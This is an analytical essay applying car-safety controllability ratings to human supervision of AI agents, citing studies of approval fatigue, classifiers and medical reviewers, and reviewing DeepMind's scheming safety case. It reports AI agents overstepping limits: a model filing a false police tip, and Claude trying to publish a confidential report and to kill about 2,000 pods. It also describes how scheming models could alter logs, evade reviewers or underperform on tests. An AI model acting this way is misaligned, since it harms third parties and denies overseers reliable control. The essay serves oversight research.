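Under Shinde and colleagues' proposal, developers would inject faults in tests and assign the class from the lower confidence bound of the success rate. By the same calculation as for driver trials, supporting a 99.9% success rate at 95% confidence requires 2,995 successes in a row. Engineers can repeat these tests because the vehicle, unlike a human driver, doesn't learn to expect the faults. But the proposal leaves the numerical thresholds for the classes to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and situation,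 so two companies could both report T1 for fallbacks that differ considerably in reliability.

The proposal also compares the fallback the designers claim with the one the evidence supports:

Δ*T* = achievable class − designed class

Suppose engineers design a truck to pull onto the shoulder after a sensor failure (T1), but tests show that in a construction zone with no shoulder it can only stop in its lane (T2). The gap between the two is one, so the company has to qualify its claim, test further, or keep the truck out of such zones. A gap of two or more makes the claim invalid unless the company changes the design or the operating conditions. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it prevents a company from using a good result on an open highway to support a claim about a tunnel.

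Predictability combines four measures:

- whether the vehicle's path is typical for the situation;
- whether an observer can tell what it is about to do;
- whether its signals match its movements;
- how often it brakes or swerves sharply for no visible reason.

The worst of the four results sets the class, from P0 (best) to P3. Timing also matters. If a pedestrian has three seconds to decide whether to cross and needs one second to respond, the vehicle's next move has to be clear within two seconds.

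The authors then combine the two ratings into a controllability class. They start with the transferability number, add nothing for P0 or P1, one for P2 and two for P3, and cap the total at 3. A vehicle rated T1 and P2 would get 1 + 1 = 2, or C2.

The proposal is not part of ISO 26262. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that develops self-driving trucks, although the paper presents their own views, not their employers'. The paper reports no trial of the method on real vehicles.

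Shinde and colleagues say that their combined class supplements the standard's controllability rating and should not be used to relax an ASIL. But they also put it in the controllability column and associate low values with lower grades, so a developer could easily use it to lower a grade. For a potentially fatal event in everyday driving, a vehicle rated T1 and P0 would then drop from ASIL D to ASIL B, and one rated T0 and P0 would drop to QM. That would be circular, because the excellent fallback would remove the requirement to build the fallback to a high standard. Shinde and colleagues partly guard against this by generally forbidding developers to count the same fallback both to lower the grade and to meet it. It is safer to keep the C3 rating and use the transferability results as evidence that the vehicle meets the resulting grade.

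Predictability fits the existing standard more easily, because pedestrians' reactions already count towards controllability, and pedestrians react more reliably when they can tell where the vehicle is going. The measures could still mislead if engineers trained the driving software to score well on them, so Shinde and colleagues want an independent monitor to assess how the vehicle actually behaves.

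### The next edition of ISO 26262

On October 14, 2026, ISO (2026) opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5, which covers hardware, and Part 8, which covers supporting processes. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date but warned that the date could change.

The controllability rating is in Part 3. According to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, work on a new edition of that part began in October 2024, and its title will change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Until the new edition appears, engineers assessing driverless cars have to use the 2018 classes, which ISO based on people's ability to react.

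## Whether people can supervise AI agents in practice

The car standard's assumptions about drivers rest on a century of experience. Evidence about people who supervise AI agents is much newer and comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of 998,481 sampled actions by agents running on the company's Claude models. The evidence is still enough to check most of the assumptions behind lowering a tier, which are that someone is paying attention, notices the failure, knows the right response, and has the time, authority and means to carry it out.

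### Attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked most subscribers by default for approval before each edit or command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise the agent. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had added rules that let practically any command run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the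 permission checks off.

Anthropic then tested how many dangerous commands people would catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

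This design resembles the car industry's driver trials, because each person faced one unexpected failure during ordinary work. A C2 rating requires 90% of people to avert the harm, so the testers' success rate would have had to be more than six times higher to earn any credit. Developers protecting their own data might look harder than testers in a borrowed environment with none of their own data at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. These factors seem unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

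The automated check, called auto mode, uses a classifier: a model that judges each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and classifier had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier misses tend to look harmless to people too. A company cannot assume that a human reviewer will catch the usual share of the dangerous commands its software misses.

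Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode is also a fallback, so switching to it removes the human approval that a controllability rating would depend on, even though the switch may well make Claude Code safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

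Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

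That is a reasonable account of many users, since someone who interrupts has evidently been watching. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many turns needed interrupting, and many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

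People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones and 73% overall. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

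People seem to review larger decisions more attentively. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans, thirteen times the rejection rate for single commands. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan for being clumsy and Anthropic reports no test with deliberately dangerous plans. Still, the difference suggests that a company with limited human attention should prioritize reviewing plans over individual commands.

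### Recognizing a wrong answer

An attentive supervisor still has to recognize the failure. Many studies of people working with AI report average accuracy, which can hide poor supervision. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, and its supervisor accepts all its correct answers and corrects one in five of its wrong ones. Together they are right 96% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20), but the supervisor prevents only 20% of the failures, which corresponds to a controllability rating of C3. To rate controllability, assessors need to know what people do when the system is wrong.

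Medicine has some of the best data on whether people can supervise AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated how suspicious each image looked using the standard BI-RADS categories, and saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

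When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience made the drop much smaller, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. The AI was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was much higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, so these percentages may not apply to a real product. Rarer errors could be even harder to catch, since reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

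*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reviews several randomized trials of language models. In one, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion, but again, physician and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. When a pair does no better than its AI member, the human is either correcting few of the AI's errors or introducing about as many new errors as they correct.

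Other studies tested the effect of bad advice directly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions sharply reduced the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below their unaided level. The people who most need an AI's help are probably also the least able to recognize its errors.

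Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study it reviews, explanations that contained errors still made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown. A company that adds explanations to an agent's requests should test whether the explanations help reviewers reject bad actions or only make reviewers more likely to approve any action.

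The most encouraging result comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI assistance. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist did harm by adopting the error, under the study's strict definition. The other 108 are 90% of the total, exactly the threshold for C2, but the lower 95% confidence bound is only about 84%, and pathologists may have gotten some of those 108 wrong for other reasons. The result still shows that specialists with a good tool can resist most of its errors, and the 90% is far above the 20% to 46% in the mammography experiment.

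#### Bias that no single decision reveals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

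These overseers departed from the AI's recommendations 45% of the time, so an auditor who counted overrides would have seen very active supervision. But they overrode fair advice as often as unfair advice, so the overrides gave no protection against the AI's bias. One likely reason is that discrimination is often invisible in a single decision. Choosing one well-qualified applicant over another looks reasonable until someone compares hundreds of such choices, and the person handling each day's applications never makes that comparison.

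HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signaled the candidates' race. Participants first chose without help and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to reproduce the bias in the advice.

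People sometimes correct an algorithm's bad recommendations, as child welfare staff did in an example from The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. But the article also reports its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Child welfare staff may do better because they know things about a family that the algorithm does not, whereas a supervisor who sees only an agent's own summary has no such extra information.

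### Time to review

In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer contributed 100 lines a day and a colleague spent an hour reviewing them, or 36 seconds per line. With 45 times as much code, the same hour would allow 0.8 seconds per line, barely enough to read it. Reviewing at the old pace would take 45 hours a day, and even a full eight-hour day of review would allow only 6.4 seconds per line.

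A reviewer could instead keep the old pace and read one line in 45, or 2.2% of the code. To catch 90% of the harmful lines, that 2.2% would have to contain at least 90% of them, and if it contained only 90%, the reviewer would have to recognize every one. Tests, scanning tools and other models can help choose what to read, and much new code is probably routine. But the result would then depend mostly on the software that selects the code, so the company would need evidence about that software as well as about the reviewer.

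The calculation assumes that people first see the code when they review it, which is often untrue. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone who has steered a change already knows what it should do and can spot a mistake much faster than a newcomer, which supports crediting human intervention in programming. But steering means helping the agent finish the job, and a developer can do that well without noticing a security hole in code they never discussed. The figure may also fall as agents improve, so credit based on it would need regular checking.

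The time available to supervise an agent varies widely from turn to turn. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. If the engineer divides attention evenly among four sessions, they will see a harm that takes only seconds at most a quarter of the time. The engineer goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

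If ten agents each perform 200 actions a day and each action takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing all 2,000 actions takes nearly 17 hours, or about two full-time reviewers. At that rate, a company with 100,000 agents would need about 21,000 reviewers, who would also face the kind of repetitive approval that wore down Anthropic's testers.

### A false tip to the police

On the night of Saturday, July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not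 sending forms in general.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on September 28, and nine more to tell the police, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the incident until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

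Anyone at Anthropic who had read the form before the model sent it would have known it was false, because a language model could not have been standing on a street in Philadelphia. They would have needed only the chance to look, not special expertise or a faster stop button. If the harm in question is detectives following a false lead, they could have started within days, and discovery after 72 days would have come far too late, so the event is C3. The spam marking did prevent that harm, but the police did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, which a company would need to know before relying on the same protection again.

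Anthropic could find the model's output weeks later because it was still on record. Logging on this scale is valuable, but people can't search the logs by hand. A person reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about a million working days, or roughly 4,000 years at 250 days a year, to get through the number reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such a search depends on automated monitors, with people checking what the monitors flag.

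### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A developer can interrupt Claude Code at any moment, and an administrator can turn off auto mode for a whole organization. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier used in tests of the company's models. If a model unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the software stops the agent before the human hears about it, human supervision is a fallback here too.

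The people whom an agent may harm often have none of these controls. The Philadelphia police could not stop the model or ask its operator to stop it, because they did not know it was there. Drivers have a strong motive to brake because they will be in the crash, but an agent's supervisor may suffer little from its mistakes. In interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Formal authority to overrule a system may therefore achieve little if the supervisor's employer benefits from the system's decision, or if nobody has explained when to overrule it.

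Software also has large advantages over a moving car. In the earlier lane-centering example, the car crosses the lane marking 1.4 seconds after it starts to drift, whether or not the driver is ready. An agent that asks for permission can wait a minute or a whole weekend, usually without making anything worse, so a company can give its reviewers time to decide. It can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a bad command can't reach anything important. Version control keeps earlier states of the code, so a developer who finds a fault today can return to last week's version.

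Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stops to request clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A car can similarly ask its driver to take over, but an agent can pause while it waits. However, an agent that has confidently misunderstood its task has no reason to ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

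Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible is perhaps the best argument for human review. If people checked only those actions, the ten agents in the earlier calculation would need 16 reviews a day, which would take one reviewer eight minutes. The 100,000 agents would need 160,000 reviews a day, which would take about 170 reviewers instead of 21,000. With so few requests, reviewers could also spend longer on each one.

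This argument has two weak points. First, Claude classified the actions, mostly without knowing what happened afterwards, and most of the sample was programming. An agent that handles customer email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Second, people may judge requests poorly even when they see few of them. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when fatigue could explain little of the failure. Selecting fewer actions for review makes careful review feasible, but the company still has to show that the review works.

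Examples from inside Anthropic show that programming agents can do lasting damage too. After failing to upload a confidential report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's software runs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the actions in both cases. An engineer might have been able to restart the training jobs from a saved copy, but nobody could have undone the disclosure once strangers had read the report.

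### Ratings by type of task

These findings support different ratings for different kinds of work:

| Task | Evidence | Defensible class |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes with obvious symptoms, held for testing before release | People have time to review and can restore earlier versions; no known trial with planted faults | C1 plausible, if a trial confirms it |
| Approving single commands | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous ones | C3 |
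| Checking hiring or lending advice for bias | Overseers followed fair and biased advice equally often | C3 |
| Reading medical images with AI | 20% to 46% correct after wrong advice in mammography; harm from 10% of wrong predictions in lung pathology | C3, close to C2 in the best case |
| Sending, publishing or filing something outside the company | Often irreversible; the false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days | C3, unless the action waits for a reviewer whom the company has tested |
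| Approving plans before work starts | Users reject 39%; no known trial with dangerous plans | Unmeasured |
| Legal and financial work by agents | Checking may take as much expertise as doing the work | Unmeasured |
| Long unattended runs and many agents at once | No known catch rate | Unmeasured |

The C1 entry is narrow. If an agent's change breaks a program, a test fails, and the developer sees the failure and restores the old version. Nearly every competent developer could do this, and the agent's work can wait in the meantime. But the same change might also open a security hole that no test detects. The developer can undo the change just as easily, but only after someone notices the hole, and by then an intruder may have copied the company's data. Assessors should rate the two faults as separate hazardous events, as with the deleted database and its backup. The broken program might be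 rated C1, but the hidden hole should stay at C3.

Anthropic warns against extending its findings from programming to other fields. People can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may have to repeat much of the research. If no one has measured how well people can supervise an agent on a task, the task should get C3 for now, because analysts using the car standard are supposed to choose the more demanding class when in doubt.

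Human controllability is likely to be hardest to measure when agents work unattended. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents run research experiments overnight and return finished code for review by morning. A careful engineer may find a fault in that code before anyone uses it, so the review could justify controllability credit for faults in the code, but not for anything the agents had already sent, deleted or published overnight.

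## Failures that weaken the human's ability to intervene

The sixth premise behind lowering a tier is that the failure does not itself make people less able to intervene. This is usually true of cars. If the steering motor fails, the car may be harder to steer, but the driver can still see the road and feel the car drifting. The premise can be false even for physical systems, though. On the 737 MAX, the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also set off several distracting alerts.

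An AI agent's failure can more easily weaken people's ability to intervene, because they often judge the agent's work from material it produced, such as its activity report, its explanation of a decision, or the tests it wrote for its own code. A mistake in the work can carry over into that material. The person checking a wrong output may find it convincing. Staff who delegate more and more may lose the understanding they need to spot a failure. A model may also deliberately hide what it is doing. A company that rules out one of these problems can still have the others.

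### Wrong outputs that persuade

A study of medical screening shows how to describe this dependence mathematically. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analyzed software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist to examine. They split the specialist's chance of missing a cancer according to whether the software had marked it:

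P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

A controllability rating depends only on the probability that the person fails given that the machine fails, written P(person fails | machine fails), because analysts assume the malfunction has already happened. If this probability equals P(person fails | machine succeeds), the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Strigini and colleagues saw no reason to assume independence, since some cancers may be hard for both the specialist and the software to detect, and the software's marks may bias the specialist.

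*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reported that software that marks possible signs of cancer reduced some specialists' errors on some cases but increased others' errors. Users said they mistrusted the software, so complacency does not fully explain the errors. A specialist may stop searching too early, or may demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an area the software has not marked. A more sensitive tool can also produce more false alarms, which take up time the specialist needs to look for what the tool missed. Telling specialists to be more careful would therefore solve only part of the problem.

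Wrong advice does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. It rose by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, but that increase was not statistically significant. The help therefore did little in the cases where a supervisor would need to overrule the AI, although the participants were members of the public and specialists might do better.

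### How dependence changes the chance of harm

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its tasks, and a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. If the two rates are independent, harm occurs in 1% × 10% = 0.1% of tasks, or 100 in every 100,000. The reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, which is just enough to qualify for C2.

Now suppose that one task in ten is hard for both the agent and the reviewer:

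| Type of task | Share of tasks | Agent's error rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Harms per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 9.1% | 55% | 500.5 |
| All tasks | 100% | 1% | 10% | 505 |

The average error and miss rates are the same as before, but the harm is five times as great. The agent makes 910 of its 1,000 mistakes on hard tasks, where the reviewer misses more than half of them. Overall, the reviewer catches only 49.5% of the agent's mistakes, which rates as C3. In this example, the reviewer misses so many because the same tasks are difficult for both the agent and the reviewer, not because anyone has misled the reviewer.

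Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula:

P(harm) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the agent tends to err on the same tasks on which the reviewer tends to miss errors. Here it is 0.405%, about four times the 0.1% rate of uncaught errors expected under independence. Ghanem also proposes a ratio companies could measure, the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes divided by the miss rate on mistakes planted independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. If the company in the example planted mistakes evenly across all tasks, it would measure a 10% miss rate, so the ratio would be 50.5% / 10%, or about 5.

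A trial with planted mistakes can therefore give a reviewer an undeserved C2 rating, so the planted mistakes have to resemble the agent's own in kind and difficulty. Ghanem's article is conceptual and does not measure the ratio for human reviewers, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that people and models find the same things hard. When people answered without help, the majority answer was wrong on 50.1% of questions, and the model was wrong on 31.1%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 15.6% of questions. But people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, which implies that both were wrong on about 22%. Similarly, Anthropic's testers did even worse on the dangerous commands that the company's classifier had missed.

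If the agent's output also influences the reviewer, the dependence can be stronger still. Nuclear engineers have a standard way of adjusting for one human error that makes another more likely, called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its five equations into one. If *k* is the miss rate under independence and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then:

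miss rate after a failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Applied to two reviewers, one ten times better than the other, the formula gives these miss rates:

| Dependence | *a* | Reviewer who would miss 10% | Reviewer who would miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% (C2) | 1% (C1) |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% (C3) | 6% (C2) |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 23% (C3) | 15% (C3) |
| High | 0.5 | 55% (C3) | 50.5% (C3) |
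| Complete | 1 | 100% (C3) | 100% (C3) |

The first reviewer loses all credit at low dependence, and the second loses it at moderate dependence. Even a perfect reviewer cannot bring the miss rate below *a*. If dependence is high, hiring the better reviewer cuts the miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%. A company would gain more by giving its existing reviewer a source of information that the agent cannot affect.

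These figures are illustrative. THERP describes successive human actions, so applying it to an AI system and its reviewer is an analogy. Its creators also chose the levels of dependence without a documented basis. Yang and Park estimated *a* from student operators' errors in a nuclear plant simulator and got values from about 0.2 to 1 for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate came from at most 16 trials and one or two joint failures, so the values are very uncertain.

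### Keeping the reviewer independent

The order of work affects how independent a reviewer is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous situation, but argues that when AI advises people or audits their work, its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. When an agent does the work and a person checks it, Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. This is sensible, although Strigini and colleagues warned that X-ray specialists might not follow such a procedure even if asked.

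A reviewer might have to redo an agent's whole task to form a fully independent judgment of it. Starting from records that the agent did not write takes less work. For example, the reviewer could check whether the warehouse received a returned item before reading why the agent wants to refund the customer.

The most favorable rating that the evidence on programming agents supports is C1, for faulty code that fails a test before release, but dependence limits this rating too. As Ghanem points out, tests written by the same process as the code share its assumptions. If an agent misunderstands how a discount should work, it may write the wrong calculation and a test that confirms it, so the developer sees a passing test. The C1 rating is defensible only if the test comes from a person or system that does not share the agent's misunderstanding.

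### Losing the understanding needed to intervene

People can also lose the ability to intervene long before anything fails. As an AI system does good work, its users give it more autonomy and check it less, until they no longer understand the work well enough to recognize a problem. This can happen even if the model does exactly what its developers intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of control highly plausible without strong oversight, citing similar drift in other safety-conscious industries, but does not measure how quickly it happens with AI.

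More reliable agents may make the problem worse. Ghanem cites Bainbridge's four-decade-old observation that when automation is reliable, people have to take over less often, but in harder cases and with less practice. Suppose an upgrade cuts an agent's error rate from 1% to 0.2%, but reviewers then see so few mistakes, and do so little of the task themselves, that their miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. Harm still occurs in 0.1% of tasks, so the upgrade does not reduce harm, and the controllability rating has worsened from C2 to C3.

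Reviewers may not notice their own skills declining. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem suggests scheduling regular practice without AI and periodically testing how many planted faults people catch unaided. An agent's supervisor may go months without doing the underlying work, so a controllability rating for supervisors should expire unless the company repeats the trial.

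### Deliberate concealment

AI researchers use "scheming" to mean that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model would try to avoid detection, for example by choosing actions that reviewers rarely question or by altering logs, whereas an ordinary mistake may go undetected by chance. Successful concealment corresponds to complete dependence in the THERP formula, where even an excellent reviewer misses every failure. In 2026, AI agents worked around restrictions in tests and in companies' internal use. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that year, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the preceding six months.

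Barrett and colleagues argue that covert misbehavior implies limited controllability by definition. This is clearly true when concealment succeeds, because people cannot react in time to something they do not notice. But "covert" also covers failed attempts at concealment, which may leave obvious traces. The controllability class therefore still depends on the share of attempts that people would catch before the harm occurs. If nobody has measured that share, the cautious rating is C3.

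### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues made this argument in an April 2026 review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Six reviewers each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total.

DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it did poorly on tests of two abilities that DeepMind considers necessary for such harm. These are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows enough about its own circumstances to exploit them. This approach avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has good aims.

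The safety case did not define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This is far more harm than an S3 rating requires.

DeepMind had not rated the criticality of the deployment either, so the reviewers did this themselves from the same three factors that the car standard uses:

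| Factor | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Highest | Possible outcomes include attacks on critical infrastructure and worldwide disruption of Google's services |
| Exposure | Substantial | "Internal deployment" could cover all of Google, including products with billions of users |
| Controllability | Uncertain | Scheming is covert, and the case does not specify how people would oversee the model |

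The reviewers concluded that the deployment had high criticality and that a comparable system in a car or aircraft would face the strictest assurance requirements. They did not assign numbered classes, so the ASIL depends on how one translates their words into ratings. S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D, but S3, E3 and C2 gives only ASIL B. The reviewers also cited the reach of Google's services under both severity and exposure, which risks counting the same fact twice. Their verdict is still reasonable as the more cautious reading.

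The reviewers' doubts about controllability went beyond the definition of scheming. DeepMind had assumed that AI would be overseen at least as effectively as human employees are, but its paper did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers considered this a test of persuasion more than stealth. The distinction matters little for controllability, since a supervisor whom the model has persuaded will not intervene.

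The review is limited by how little contact the reviewers had with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it may have relevant unpublished analyses. It does not appear to have published a reply. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone.

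### If a model cannot conceal its actions

If DeepMind's argument is correct, deliberate concealment is not a problem. Supervisors can respond to a model that cannot hide its actions as well as they could to an ordinary mistake, so concealment does not undermine the sixth premise. Persuasive errors and the gradual loss of understanding remain threats to it, because neither requires a model to hide anything.

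Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on DeepMind's tests of situational awareness and stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack these abilities in deployment. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it.

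DeepMind also mainly tested the model in isolation, whereas a deployed agent has tools, memory and instructions that may supply knowledge the model lacks. The model might have underperformed on purpose if it recognized that it was being tested. The reviewers did not quantify their doubts because they thought the necessary probabilities would be too subjective.

The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. These accidents show that people may fail to prevent enormous harm even when nobody is hiding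 anything, but they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

A company cannot use a model's inability to scheme as proof that its supervisors can control the model. In DeepMind's argument, a model needs exceptional stealth only because human oversight would catch a less stealthy one. The argument assumes effective oversight, so using it to justify credit for human intervention would be circular, and the company would still have to test its supervisors.

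Evidence of inability also goes out of date as models improve. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, so the case does not cover the current Gemini 4 models. Barrett and colleagues note that developers want models to be better at planning and understanding people, and both skills could also help a model deceive.

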